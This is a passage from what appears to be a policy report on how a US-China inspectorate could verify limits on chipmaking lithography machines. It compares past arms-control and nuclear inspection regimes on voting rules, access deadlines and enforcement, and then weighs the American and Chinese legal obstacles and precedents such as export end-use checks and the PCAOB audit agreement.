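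The chair did make a difference to the reports. In June 1962 the commission issued a special report on Vietnam over a Polish dissent, and the Indian delegation wrote a rebuttal of the dissent, according to the Office of the Historian's *208. Editorial Note*. The published volume included letters protesting to both Saigon and Hanoi that they were not cooperating with inspections for war material. India and Canada could therefore say publicly that both governments were blocking inspections, which the Swedes and Swiss had not managed to do in Korea, but this did not get them into the ports.

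The Paris agreement of 1973 dropped the neutral chair. The commission it set up had two communist members, Hungary and Poland, and two anti-communist ones, Canada and Indonesia, according to Clemson University. Canada left after a few months, and Iran took its place.

### Bad rules or bad relations?

| | Who employed the inspectors | Who could start a visit | What broke down first |
|---|---|---|---|
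| INF Treaty, 1988–2001 | The US and Soviet (later successor) governments | Either side alone, within a quota | Use of the X-ray scanner, for about a month |
| New START, 2011–2020 | The US and Russian governments | Either side alone, within a quota | Restarting visits after the pandemic |
| Korea, 1953–1956 | The four member governments | Either side could ask, but the commission had to agree | Access in the North |
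| Vietnam, from 1954 | The Canadian, Indian and Polish governments | Teams at fixed posts had to agree unanimously | Timely access in both halves |

New START collapsed mostly because of the political relationship between the United States and Russia. Its inspection rules had worked for nine years, and Russia's conditions for restoring them concerned Ukraine. In Korea the rules were bad from the start, because the camp under suspicion could delay an investigation and then block the report. But better voting rules would not have given inspectors access to the flight log at Uiju. In Vietnam the commission's Indian chair solved the problem of the blocked report, but inspectors still could not get in on time, partly because of the unanimity rule and partly because both governments wanted to import weapons and had something to hide.

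Politics also contributed to the INF Treaty's success. The inspections began when Gorbachev was trying to end the Cold War, and the Soviet Union broke up three and a half years later. Nobody knows whether monitoring the gate at Votkinsk would have worked in 1983. The four cases are too few and too different to separate the effect of the rules from that of the politics. They all involved soldiers and weapons rather than private companies with trade secrets. They also leave out rivals who distrusted each other too much to allow any inspections, which makes inspection between enemies look more achievable than it is.

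Even so, the inspectors' governments did not learn equally much in each case. Washington knew within hours that railcars had left Votkinsk without a scan, and in August 2022 it knew that Russia had closed its missile bases to inspectors, so it could decide for itself how to respond. In Korea, the same kind of refusal went to a commission that could not agree on what to say about it. If the United States and China set up a joint agency for lithography, each would be wise to keep the right to initiate some visits on its own and to receive its own inspectors' findings directly, even when the agency cannot agree on a report.

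ABACC avoids part of the Korean problem because its Secretariat can send inspectors without a vote by the two governments' representatives. But unresolved anomalies go to its Commission, which is evenly split like the one at Panmunjom. There is no comparable record for judging the Euratom model. Neither the two superpowers nor the camps in Korea and Vietnam gave inspectors legal powers over the sites they visited, and in all four cases the host decided whether to let them in.

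## Which decision rules prevent deadlock between two equal parties?

The treaty behind ABACC has no voting rule and leaves ABACC's Commission to write its own procedures (United Nations, 1992). A voting rule would not have helped much in a serious dispute, since the two Argentine and two Brazilian members would tie. How much a tie matters depends on what the members are deciding.

An inspection system can stall over whether to visit a site, what inspectors may see there, whether their findings amount to a violation, and how to respond if they do. ABACC and Euratom give these decisions to different people.

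| Decision | ABACC | Euratom |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to visit | The Secretariat, without a vote | The European Commission, without a vote by governments |
| What inspectors may see | Procedures agreed in advance; beyond those, the host country | The treaty and the rules for each site; the EU's Court if someone refuses |
| Whether there was a violation | The Commission, with two members from each country | The European Commission, subject to the Court |
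| What follows | Each government for itself | The European Commission for companies, the Court for states |

Neither system requires a vote on ordinary visits. If a US-China agency's board had to approve every visit, as Korea's supervisory commission had to approve special investigations, the suspected country could block an inspection before inspectors had found anything.

### Why more seats don't help

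Suppose the United States and China each fill n seats on a board, and each delegation votes as its government wishes. A simple majority of the 2n votes is n + 1, so each side is always one vote short of a majority. With ten seats each, for example, a side needs 11 votes. A two-thirds rule would widen the gap on boards with more than six seats.

The board could lower the threshold to n votes, so that either side could carry a motion alone. That would work well for visits, since the Americans could vote to see a plant in Shanghai and the Chinese one in Arizona, and both trips would go ahead. But it would fail for findings, because the board could adopt two that contradict each other, such as an American motion that SMIC had hidden a machine and a Chinese motion that it had not.

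The board can avoid deadlock over visits by letting either country approve one alone. This rule favours approval but still treats the two countries alike. Neither country would accept the same rule for finding violations, since every accusation would then count as proof. The board could instead give each country the casting vote in alternate years, but the verdict would depend on whose year it was, and the losing country could reverse it the next year.

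Members don't always vote as blocs, although all this assumes they do. The International Joint Commission, which handles disputes over the waters along the US-Canadian border, has three commissioners from each country. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Decision by the whole Commission* requires at least four of them to agree to every decision, so each decision needs support from both countries' commissioners. The commissioners promise in writing to be impartial, and they usually reach consensus. The commission's 1909 treaty also provides for an umpire to settle certain disputes if the commissioners split evenly, but both governments must first agree to use that procedure, and they never have.

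American and Chinese officials would find it much harder to vote against their own governments. The four-vote rule also lets a government obstruct quietly by leaving its three seats empty, because the other three commissioners can't decide anything alone.

### Why Euratom doesn't get stuck

Euratom has 27 member states. When their ministers vote by qualified majority, a proposal needs the support of at least 15 states (55 percent) that together have at least 65 percent of the population. Germany, the largest member, has less than a fifth of the population, so it can neither pass nor block a proposal without allies. The European Commission has one member from each state and can decide by simple majority. The Court of Justice may decide a case only with an odd number of judges, so they can't tie.

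If the two countries copied the European Union's qualified majority rule, which requires 55 percent of member states as well as a share of the population, both would have to agree. China has about four-fifths of their combined population, but it still could not pass a measure without American consent. A commission with one American and one Chinese member could tie on any vote. A court with an odd number of judges would give one country an extra judge, unless the additional judge came from a third country.

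Euratom's members also face different opponents from one vote to the next, so a government that loses on safeguards can win on farming or trade with different allies. In a two-member body, each country would lose only to its main rival, which would make any defeat much harder to accept. The United States and China could copy the inspectors' legal right of entry, and even the Court's power to order access within three days, but with no other members in the body, neither country could find new allies for the next vote.

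### A right to inspect the other side, within a quota

The simplest way to avoid a tie over inspections is to let each party order them without a vote. Under New START, the United States and Russia could each order up to 18 inspections a year on their own. The United States and China already have a similar right in Antarctica. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 lets its decision-making members send observers to each other's stations at any time, with no quota. In February 2020, an American team inspected the site on Inexpressible Island where China was building a station.

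Antarctic stations have few secrets and lose little when inspectors visit, but inspections of chip plants would need a quota. Suppose each visit stopped production for 24 hours, which is how long inspectors could stay at a missile base under the INF Treaty. A scanner that exposes 275 wafers an hour would lose 6,600 exposures per visit. If the United States used all 18 visits on one SMIC plant, the plant would lose about 5 percent of its annual production time. China could do the same to an Intel plant. The agreement should therefore limit the number of visits to each plant as well as the total.

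A quota also lets a cheater calculate the odds of being inspected. If a country declares 60 plants and the other side picks 18 of them at random each year, each plant has a 30 percent chance of a visit in a given year and about a one in three chance of going three years without one. After the eighteenth visit, the host knows there will be no more until the new year, so the inspecting government should save a few visits for December.

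Inspectors might also use a visit to learn how a rival makes its chips. A quota on visits limits how often they can do this, but only rules on what they may see can prevent it.

### Visits that go ahead unless a large majority objects

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a default rule for suspected violations. Any member can ask for a "challenge inspection" of any place in another member country. The convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* sets out the steps.

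The accusing government sends its request to the Executive Council, a body of member states, and to the Director-General, who heads the inspectorate. The request must include the information behind the suspicion. The Director-General checks that it is complete and gives the accused country at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land. The Council can call off the visit within 12 hours, but only if three-quarters of all its members consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in that decision, and the Council's discussions must not delay the inspectors.

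The Council has 41 members, and 31 have to object to stop an inspection. If the United States and China both sat on it and one challenged the other, the remaining 39 members could vote. If nine of them did not object, the inspection would go ahead.

After the inspectors land in the country, the host has up to 108 hours to let them into the plant, and the two sides may negotiate over the boundary of the site. Within the first 12 hours, the host must start recording the vehicles that leave the site. The inspection itself can last up to 84 hours. The host may cover equipment and withhold documents that have nothing to do with chemical weapons, but it must make every reasonable effort to show that it is complying.

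A chip plant might be able to remove a scanner as well as hide its patterns in four and a half days. Inspectors probably couldn't rely on vehicle records that only the host had kept, so a lithography agreement would need sealed cameras at the exits from the start.

The convention guards against abuse by having the Council review, after a challenge inspection, whether the accuser misused its right to request one. If so, the Council considers whether the accuser should bear some of the cost. No government is known to have requested a challenge inspection in almost thirty years, so overuse has not been the problem. Cuba accused the United States of breaking the convention at Guantanamo Bay but did not request an inspection there.

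In April 2018 the United States, Britain and France bombed sites in Syria a week after a chemical attack in Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have asked for a challenge inspection instead, and questions their choice of one target.

Governments have good reason to hesitate before requesting an inspection, because the request may expose an intelligence source, and inspectors who find nothing will embarrass the country that sent them. Routine visits under a quota avoid most of these problems because they take place every year and don't amount to an accusation.

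With only two countries, the Council's part of the rule disappears, because the accuser and the accused can't vote and there is no one else. That leaves each country with a right to inspect the other, and only a quota or outsiders can limit abuse of that right.

### Neutral judges in The Hague

The two parties can also give outsiders a vote. The United States and Iran had no diplomatic relations in January 1981, when they signed on to agreements brokered by Algeria that ended the hostage crisis and set up the Iran-US Claims Tribunal to settle financial claims. Each government appoints three of the tribunal's nine judges, and those six choose the other three. If they can't agree, an outside appointing authority chooses, so neither government can stop the tribunal by rejecting every candidate.

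A majority of the full tribunal is five, so each government's three judges need the votes of two of the three neutrals to prevail. Most claims went to panels of three, with one American, one Iranian and a neutral chair, who needed the vote of one of the other two to decide a case.

The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal has worked much better than one might expect, disposing of more than 3,900 claims. Americans who won could collect because $1 billion of Iran's frozen money had gone into an account that neither government controlled. Iran had to top up the account whenever it fell below $500 million, though the tribunal held in 2000 that Iran had failed to do so.

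When neutral members hold the deciding votes, both sides have a reason to pressure them. In September 1984, two of the Iranian judges on the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal physically attacked Nils Mangård, a Swedish judge. The tribunal suspended its proceedings, and Iran later replaced the two attackers. Governments usually apply pressure more subtly, such as by threatening to reduce trade with a judge's home country, and the United States and China could both do a lot of damage that way.

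A lithography board with two Americans, two Chinese and one neutral would need three votes, so the neutral member would decide every contested case. Three neutrals would be safer, because each side would then need four of seven votes and would have to convince two outsiders. Even so, the tribunal mostly decided who owed money for past events, which judges could do from documents, without entering a plant where either country kept its secrets.

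### Twenty-four days in Iran

A host can gain as much by delaying an inspection as by refusing it. The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran, six other countries and the European Union therefore set deadlines for resolving disputes over access. If the IAEA suspected undeclared nuclear work and Iran's explanations did not settle the matter, the agency could ask to visit the site. The two then had 14 days to agree on access or another way to resolve the concern. If they failed, a Joint Commission had seven days to advise on what Iran should do, and Iran had three more days to do it.

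The Joint Commission had eight members: Iran, China, Russia, the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union. Five votes were enough, so the five Western members could outvote Iran, Russia and China if they voted together. The United States left the deal in May 2018. The timetable stayed in the text, but the four remaining Western members could no longer reach five votes without Iran, Russia or China.

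Any fixed period gives the host a reason to use all of it. Supporters of the Iran deal argued that a 24-day delay didn't matter much because uranium leaves traces that are very hard to remove. Exposure logs and circuit patterns leave no such traces once a plant removes them. A missing scanner would probably leave a specially built floor and pipes leading to an empty space, but inspectors might have trouble proving what had stood there.

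As far as is publicly known, the IAEA has never taken a request through the full 24 days. When Iran refused access to two sites in January 2020, the agency used its ordinary powers and turned to its Board of Governors. Inspectors reached the sites in August and September.

The United States and China could copy the 14-, seven- and three-day periods, but not the vote in the seven-day period, because a board split evenly on day 14 would still be split on day 21. Their timetable would need to end with a default rule that the inspectors go in unless the two governments have agreed on something else. They would also want a much shorter timetable for data than for machines.

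### The refusal that went to a president

ABACC once overcame a refusal in about a week without any such timetable. Marzo described the case in the mid-1990s but did not identify the country, the plant or the information in dispute.

A site operator refused to give ABACC's inspectors some information they had asked for. The inspectors returned to headquarters in Rio and reported that they could conclude nothing about the nuclear material at the site. The evaluation officers immediately informed ABACC's Secretary, who faxed all four members of the Commission. One member, from the foreign ministry of the country concerned, told the foreign minister, who told the president. The president asked the people responsible for that part of the nuclear programme to give ABACC what it wanted. A week later ABACC had the information and could carry out the inspection.

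Marzo also said the process took "two or three days", probably meaning the time it took the news to reach the president. He saw this speed as an advantage of the bilateral system even if the answer was no.

Some of the speed came from the design. The inspectors could report that they had reached no conclusion without waiting for a vote. The fax went to both countries' members at once, so the president concerned could assume that the neighbouring government knew. (The treaty requires the Commission to report an anomaly only to the country concerned, but ABACC describes a duty to inform both governments.) The foreign ministry's seat on the Commission also helped the news reach the top of government quickly.

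The treaty obliges a country to correct an anomaly once the Commission reports it, but it doesn't let ABACC compel the operator or the president. A less willing president could have ignored the same message. But in the early 1990s, the leaders of both countries wanted to show that they controlled their nuclear programmes. In September 1990, Brazil's president, Fernando Collor, threw lime into a shaft the military had dug for a nuclear test, to show that the project was over.

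Marzo contrasted the case with the IAEA, where the Board might not meet for three months and an anomaly could take years to resolve. That comparison is a little unfair, because the longest cases tend to involve governments that don't want to cooperate. On 9 February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of two sites in North Korea. Its Board took up the matter that month and found North Korea in breach on 1 April, just over seven weeks after the request, but the inspectors still didn't get the access they had asked for.

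The president's willingness probably mattered more than the fax. The evidence for this is weak, since it is one anecdote from an ABACC official, but the North Korean case supports the same conclusion. With a good procedure, both governments can learn quickly that someone has refused, but the procedure can't make the host's leader want to solve the problem.

In 2004 Brazil refused to let IAEA inspectors see the whole of its centrifuges at Resende because it wanted to keep the design secret. Brazil and the IAEA agreed on a partial view only after months of argument. Disputes over what inspectors may see in a chip plant would probably resemble this one. The United States and China would do better to agree for each plant, before the first inspection, which equipment the operator may cover and what it must show instead.

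### Verdicts and punishments

Inspection visits are easier to make automatic than rulings on compliance, because a wrong ruling could end the whole agreement, while an unnecessary visit may lose the host a day's production. Inspectors can also visit without the two governments agreeing on anything they find.

The United States and China have already tried rulings that are adopted by default, at the World Trade Organization. Since 1995, WTO members have adopted a dispute panel's ruling unless one side appeals or every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. The loser could no longer veto a ruling alone, but any member could still veto the appointment of appeal judges. The United States used that veto, and by December 2019 only one of the three judges needed to hear an appeal was left. In September 2020 a panel ruled against American tariffs on Chinese goods. The United States appealed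 the next month to a body that could not hear the case, and the ruling has had no legal effect.

Countries have also tried to make punishment automatic. Under the Iran nuclear deal, a participant could complain to the UN Security Council about a serious breach. The old UN sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany started the process in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in late September, though Russia and China refused to recognise them. Iran had suspended cooperation with the IAEA that summer, after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites, and the sanctions did not bring the inspectors back.

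ABACC's two members, Argentina and Brazil, can't settle every dispute between themselves either, but the IAEA can intervene. Under the Quadripartite Agreement, the IAEA's Board can call for urgent action by ABACC or either country, even during a dispute. It can also report that it is unable to verify that nobody has diverted nuclear material. NTI, an American nuclear security organisation, notes that the IAEA would refer non-compliance to the Security Council. Argentina and Brazil have no veto there, but the United States and China do, so neither Washington nor Beijing could expect the Council to punish it.

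Under ABACC's treaty, disagreements over its meaning go to diplomats. If one country seriously breaks the treaty, the other may act alone to end it or suspend all or part of it, after notifying the United Nations and the Organization of American States. The treaty doesn't define a serious breach or name anyone to identify one, so the injured country judges for itself. Either country may also leave for any reason with six months' notice.

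The right to suspend part of the agreement is worth copying, because it gives a government an alternative to withdrawing. The United States and China could agree that if one of them blocked access beyond the deadline, the other could exceed its own limit by a fixed number of machines until the inspectors got in. This rule would require less judgement than one triggered by a violation, because a refusal is easier to establish. It would still invite abuse, since a government that wanted more machines could make an unreasonable request and wait for the other side to refuse. The permitted excess would have to be small enough that neither government gained much by provoking a refusal.

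For anything worse, the last resort is withdrawal. A six-month notice period would help only if inspections continued during it, so that each government could see whether the other was already installing more machines.

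## Would the United States and China accept inspectors with legal authority over their chip plants?

A rule that sends inspectors in after a deadline works only if the host government honours it when the deadline passes. That depends on the inspectorate's legitimacy, which here means that the people under inspection, from the plant manager up to the president, accept its right to decide, and that both governments trust its findings.

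A country can admit inspectors without other governments trusting their findings, and it can refuse the next inspection. In early 2021, with China's agreement, a team of 17 Chinese and 17 foreign experts studied the origins of Covid-19 in Wuhan for the World Health Organization. Joint staffing did not persuade the United States, which joined 13 other governments in complaining of delays and missing data when the report came out in March. In July China rejected a second phase that would have included audits of Wuhan laboratories.

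The United States has also dismissed inspectors' findings that it disliked. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, told the UN Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. Nine days later Vice President Dick Cheney said on television that ElBaradei "frankly is wrong", and the invasion began that week. American investigators later concluded that ElBaradei had been right.

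### Treaties, warrants and American law

A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. The president could instead ask both houses of Congress to pass an ordinary law approving the agreement. The president could also sign the agreement without Congress, but that probably would not force Intel to admit inspectors.

The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 votes to 26 in April 1997 and attached 28 conditions. One forbids the transfer of any sample collected in the United States to a laboratory abroad. By contrast, ABACC, the joint nuclear inspectorate of Brazil and Argentina, routinely sends samples across the border. If the Senate applied the same condition to lithography machines' exposure logs, Chinese inspectors could read the logs at a plant in Arizona but could not take them to China for analysis.

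The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bars unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court sided with the owner of an Idaho plumbing and electrical firm who had turned away a federal safety inspector for lacking a warrant. The Court exempts a few closely regulated trades, such as gun dealing and mining, from the warrant requirement, but it has never included chipmaking among them. A warrant for a routine inspection is fairly easy to get, though, because the agency only has to show the judge that it chose the site under a reasonable general plan, and doesn't need evidence of wrongdoing.

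Congress wrote these rules into the 1998 law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. The government first asks the owner for consent. If the owner refuses a routine inspection, officials apply for the kind of administrative warrant just described. If the owner refuses a challenge inspection, officials need a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause.

The stricter standard therefore applies when another country suspects cheating. Under a similar law for lithography, China would have to give American officials enough evidence to satisfy an American judge, and the judge could still refuse. The convention permits this by letting a country take account of its constitutional limits on searches. Routine visits under a quota would need only the easier kind of warrant.

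The 1998 law also puts duties on companies directly. It originally set a civil penalty of up to $25,000 for refusing a lawful inspection, a small sum for a company that owns a $150 million machine. A company can sue the US government if the inspectors' conduct causes it to lose trade secrets. Such claims could be very large in the chip industry, and the Treasury would have to pay them.

### Who may give Intel an order?

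If an official of a US-China inspectorate could order Intel to switch off a machine, rather than just count the machines in its plant, Intel's lawyers would certainly challenge the official's authority. The Constitution specifies how people who exercise significant federal authority must be appointed, and the official would not have been appointed that way.

American courts have been wary of enforcing decisions made by international bodies. In 2006 a federal appeals court in Washington held that decisions made by members of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, after the United States had joined were not law that American courts could enforce. It added that treating them as enforceable law would raise serious constitutional questions about delegating power to an international body. Two years later, in *Medellín v. Texas*, the Supreme Court held that a judgment of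 the International Court of Justice did not automatically bind American courts.

A partial exception dates from 1989, when panels of experts from the United States and Canada, and later Mexico, began reviewing certain American import duties in place of American courts. Their decisions are binding, but the panels apply American law and send their decisions to a US government agency, never to a private company. Opponents have sued without getting a ruling on whether the arrangement is constitutional. The panels are also easier for the United States to accept because their foreign members are Canadian and Mexican rather than Chinese.

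Congress could avoid much of this problem by writing the technical rules into an American statute and having American officials issue the orders. If Intel failed to show the inspectors a machine, they would report it, and the Commerce Department would order Intel to show it to them. That could work well, but it would not be much like Euratom, where the Commission's decisions bind operators directly.

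### The national security exceptions

The 1998 US law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse any inspection that may threaten national security, a right the convention itself does not give countries. No president seems to have used this power, but any Chinese negotiator would notice it.

The United States wrote a similar exception into its Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the IAEA wider access than ordinary safeguards do. Under the exception, the IAEA gets no access to activities of "direct national security significance" or to associated places and information. The United States signed the protocol in 1998, the Senate approved it in 2004, and it took effect in January 2009. The implementing law, passed in 2006, again relies on consent and warrants and requires US officials to accompany the inspectors at all times.

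The protocol's exception does little harm at nuclear sites, because the United States has nuclear weapons and nobody relies on the IAEA to prove otherwise. At chip plants, a similar exception could make the count of lithography machines useless. In September 2024 the US government awarded Intel up to $3 billion to make chips for the American military. Under such an exception, Washington could close every building involved in that work to inspectors, and Beijing could do the same for any SMIC plant with a military customer. A usable exception would cover the military wafers and their patterns but let inspectors count the machines.

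### What China has accepted and refused

China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 calls for respect for national sovereignty and supports UN discussions about an international body to govern AI. In *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a paper from an American national laboratory, Camp and Bachman (2025) found that the two countries' policy statements differ on the role of such bodies. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI.

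China's stated positions seem more favourable to a supranational inspectorate than those of the United States. But supporting discussions about an institution is much easier than letting its inspectors search a plant in Shanghai, so China's behaviour under existing agreements is better evidence of whether it would accept them.

China signed a voluntary safeguards agreement with the IAEA in 1988. China offers a list of civil nuclear sites, the IAEA chooses which to inspect, and China can remove sites from the list. The United States has had a similar arrangement since 1980. China was also the first of the five recognised nuclear powers to bring an Additional Protocol into force, in 2002, though its version mostly covers information about nuclear dealings with countries that have no nuclear weapons. A voluntary list of chip plants would be a reasonable way to train inspectors and test seals,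 but it would be worthless for verifying a ceiling because either country could leave out the plants that mattered.

Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention go further. China and the United States both ratified the convention on 25 April 1997, and inspectors have since made hundreds of visits to China. Some of these were to Japanese chemical weapons left behind after the Second World War, which China wants Japan to destroy, so China benefits from the system. Chinese regulations require chemical companies to accept the inspectors, much as the 1998 law does in the United States. Both countries therefore already admit international inspectors to industrial plants, which is the closest arrangement to a chip inspectorate that either has accepted.

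China has been much less willing to accept judgements. When it signed the convention in 1993, it declared that countries should not abuse challenge inspections to harm security interests unrelated to chemical weapons. In the talks on a nuclear test ban, it held out for a rule that an inspection needs a large vote in favour, and the negotiators settled on 30 votes out of 51. In June 2018 the members of the chemical weapons organisation voted by 82 to 24 to let it name those responsible for attacks, and China voted against. China also rejected a 2016 ruling against its claims in the South China Sea. (The United States has a similar history. In the 1980s it refused to take further part in Nicaragua's case at the International Court of Justice, which it lost.)

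China also had a bad experience with an inspection in 1993, when the United States accused a Chinese freighter, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. China eventually let Saudi officials, advised by American experts, search the ship in the port of Dammam. They found no such ingredients, but the United States refused to apologise. An inspection that clears China can therefore still leave Beijing aggrieved, especially if the accuser faces no consequences for being wrong.

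Chinese law would need changes too. The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. That rule would probably also apply if a supranational inspectorate backed by a court asked SMIC for an exposure log. China's leaders could change the law far more easily than an American president could get 67 votes in the Senate. But they could also reverse the change, and a foreign inspector would have no independent Chinese court to appeal to.

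The political mood is not promising. *The Uninvited Inspectors* (王, 2026), a commentary published on the state-run China Economic Net, described a visit to Beijing, Shanghai and Hangzhou by members of a commission that advises the US Congress on China. They failed to get meetings with some of China's leading technology companies. They had no right to inspect anything, and the commission had urged tighter export controls the year before.

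### American officers who check exported goods

American officials already visit Chinese companies, including chipmakers. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, carries out end-use checks. An officer confirms that a foreign buyer is genuine, or that goods already shipped are where they should be and are being used as agreed.

China obstructed the visits for years. In April 2004 the two countries' commerce ministries exchanged letters setting out a procedure for them, and by that October a senior American official, Kenneth Juster, said the visits had become more routine, according to *China Cooperating on Verifying Technology Exports, Official Says* (2004). For some licensed goods, the Chinese importer must also obtain an end-user statement from China's commerce ministry, according to the International Trade Administration's *China Country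 Commercial Guide*.

Each visit by American officers needs China's approval and must take place within 180 days of shipment. In other countries, the officers can usually return for up to five years. A 180-day limit would be far too short for a lithography machine, which a plant can use for decades and could move after the limit passed.

In October 2022, the United States put 31 Chinese companies on its Unverified List, a warning to exporters that officials have been unable to check a buyer. The best known was YMTC, China's leading maker of memory chips (Export Compliance Daily, 2022). A new rule also allowed the United States to put a company on the much harsher Entity List, which can cut it off from American technology, if its host government kept refusing to cooperate with checks (Federal Register, 2022).

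A law firm's note, *US Commerce Department Adds Dozens of High Tech Chinese Companies*, describes the policy's two steps. If the host government prevents a check for 60 days, officials start adding the company to the Unverified List. After 60 more days without a check, the company goes on the Entity List. The Commerce Department also removed 27 entities from the Unverified List after verifying them, so cooperation brought a visible reward.

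The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts to Combat* (2026) gives figures for checks made after goods were shipped to China and Hong Kong. The American fiscal year begins in October of the previous calendar year.

| Fiscal year | Exports | Checks selected |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,565,597 | 84 |
| 2021 | 2,067,020 | 84 |
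| 2022 | 2,023,405 | 62 |
| 2023 | 1,907,162 | 238 |
| 2024 | 1,786,369 | 174 |

The number of checks nearly quadrupled in fiscal 2023, which began a week before the new policy. The threat may well have caused the increase, but China also dropped its pandemic restrictions that winter, which made travel much easier, and the two effects can't be separated from these figures. Even with the increase, the total of 642 checks is about one for every 14,600 exports.

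The Office of Inspector General found 99 of these checks still open, including 23 that nobody had carried out. In most of the other 76, an officer had made the visit, but staff had not rated the result and closed the case on time. Half of those 76 had been open for more than a year. In 13 cases, staff failed to put Chinese parties with unsatisfactory results on a watch list. The auditors blamed weak supervision in Washington rather than Chinese refusals, and a supervisor partly blamed a computer system that sends no reminders.

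American negotiators would be in an awkward position if they demanded a legal right to enter SMIC's plants at any time. Chinese negotiators could reasonably ask why American officials had not carried out 23 checks they were permitted to make.

### American inspectors and Chinese audit files

In the other arrangement, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), an American regulator, inspects the accounting firms that audit companies listed on US stock exchanges. It works in more than 50 jurisdictions, but the Chinese authorities obstructed its work in mainland China and Hong Kong for more than a decade.

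Congress found a way to apply pressure. Under a law passed in 2020, if China blocked the inspectors for three years in a row, the affected companies' shares could no longer trade in the United States. (Congress cut this to two years in December 2022.) On 26 August 2022 the PCAOB signed an agreement with China's securities regulator and finance ministry. It gave the Americans three things:

- sole discretion to choose the firms, audits and possible violations to examine, without consulting the Chinese authorities
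- complete audit papers, with the right to keep what they need
- direct access to interview and take testimony from the staff involved

The board then tested the agreement. More than 30 of its staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong that autumn, according to the PCAOB's December 2022 account. They inspected two firms, KPMG Huazhen and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong, and eight of their audits. They deliberately chose types of audit that China had previously closed to them, including those of large state-owned companies. They also set two deadlines for handing over documents, to test whether the Chinese would comply, and the Chinese met both. On 15 December the board withdrew its finding that China was obstructing it.

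The South China Morning Post reported that China had never before let audit records leave the mainland for inspection. With that access, the PCAOB published its first inspection reports on firms in mainland China and Hong Kong in May 2023, and in November it imposed $7.9 million in fines on three China-based firms and four individuals, according to its *All International Updates*.

The two governments described the agreement differently. The American side spoke of direct access with "no loopholes and no exceptions". The Chinese regulator said the inspectors would get the papers through Chinese officials, who would also take part in interviews. It also stressed that the agreement is reciprocal, since either country can inspect audit firms in the other. In practice only the United States carries out inspections, but the wording let Beijing present a concession made under threat as cooperation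 between equals. A chip agreement would also need wording that lets a government present its concessions in this way.

American critics doubt that the access is as complete as it looked in 2022. In letters from July 2025, two Republican committee chairmen complained that significant gaps remained (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar, Scott Demand Answers from SEC and PCAOB on Chinese Companies’ Access*, 2025). Paul Atkins, who chairs the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the board, told senators in February 2026 that Chinese auditors would be one of the new board's main issues (Bloomberg Tax, *Chinese Auditor Oversight Set for Renewed Scrutiny Under Atkins*, 2026). Roland (2026) wrote in *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance* that the board would look into suspicions that China was gaming the deal.

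The agreement was still working in October 2026. The board's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in mainland China, where he watched an inspection in Shanghai and then met the head of the securities regulator and a vice minister of finance in Beijing on 14 October (China Economic Review, *US top auditor visits China for inspections*, 2026). Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) reports that this was the first mainland visit by the head of the board since the agreement, and that the American side repeated that it would not lower its standards.

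### How far the comparison goes

No Chinese officer checks how Intel uses Chinese goods, and no Chinese regulator inspects the files of Intel's auditors, so neither arrangement shows whether Americans would accept inspection. They do suggest that China will admit American officials when refusing would mean losing something specific, such as a stock market listing or a supply of parts.

Companies could also avoid the audits by leaving American exchanges and raising money elsewhere. In August 2022, two weeks before the audit agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and Sinopec, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. A ceiling on lithography machines would be meaningless if SMIC could similarly opt out of inspection.

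*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) argues that Washington should not let China trade promises on AI safety for looser chip controls. That is sensible for an exchange about safety testing, which works badly as a grudging concession. But an inspectorate would need some kind of bargain, and looser chip controls are the most obvious thing for the United States to offer. China could probably use its rare earth exports, which it restricted during the 2025 trade dispute, to press for access to American plants.

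### Applying the two tests to the designs

| | Acceptance | Belief |
|---|---|---|
| Agency like ABACC | Plausible for counts and routine visits; neither country submits to a verdict | Each capital trusts its own nationals, but not the other's accusations |
| Inspectorate like Euratom | Doubtful in Washington on constitutional grounds and in Beijing on grounds of sovereignty | Possible if most staff are outsiders, but a finding against either country would be hard to sell there |

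One attraction of supranational authority is that SMIC and Intel would face a single set of rules, which neither government could quietly relax for its own company. Inspectors could demand records directly from the companies, without a ministry reviewing them first. A permanent body with its own staff and budget might also keep working when relations deteriorated. Euratom's rules, for example, continued to apply in British plants for four and a half years after the 2016 vote to leave the European Union.

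The United States and China could get some of these benefits without transferring sovereignty. Their chemical weapons laws show that each country can impose the duty on companies itself, and a treaty could require both to pass the same text. The evidence on continuity is mixed. Britain wanted an orderly exit and had no dispute with the inspectors, and the audit agreement survived the tariff war of 2025 even though no supranational body supports it.

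Reciprocity is much easier to explain at home. A president can tell voters that the Chinese may inspect American machines because Americans may inspect Chinese ones, and that no foreign body has gained power over the country. In May 1988 the Senate approved the INF Treaty by 93 votes to 5, a far larger majority than the chemical weapons treaty got. It did so even though the INF Treaty put Soviet inspectors at the gate of a private company's factory in Utah for 13 years. The comparison is rough, because Ronald Reagan's support reassured conservatives and the INF Treaty affected far fewer companies.

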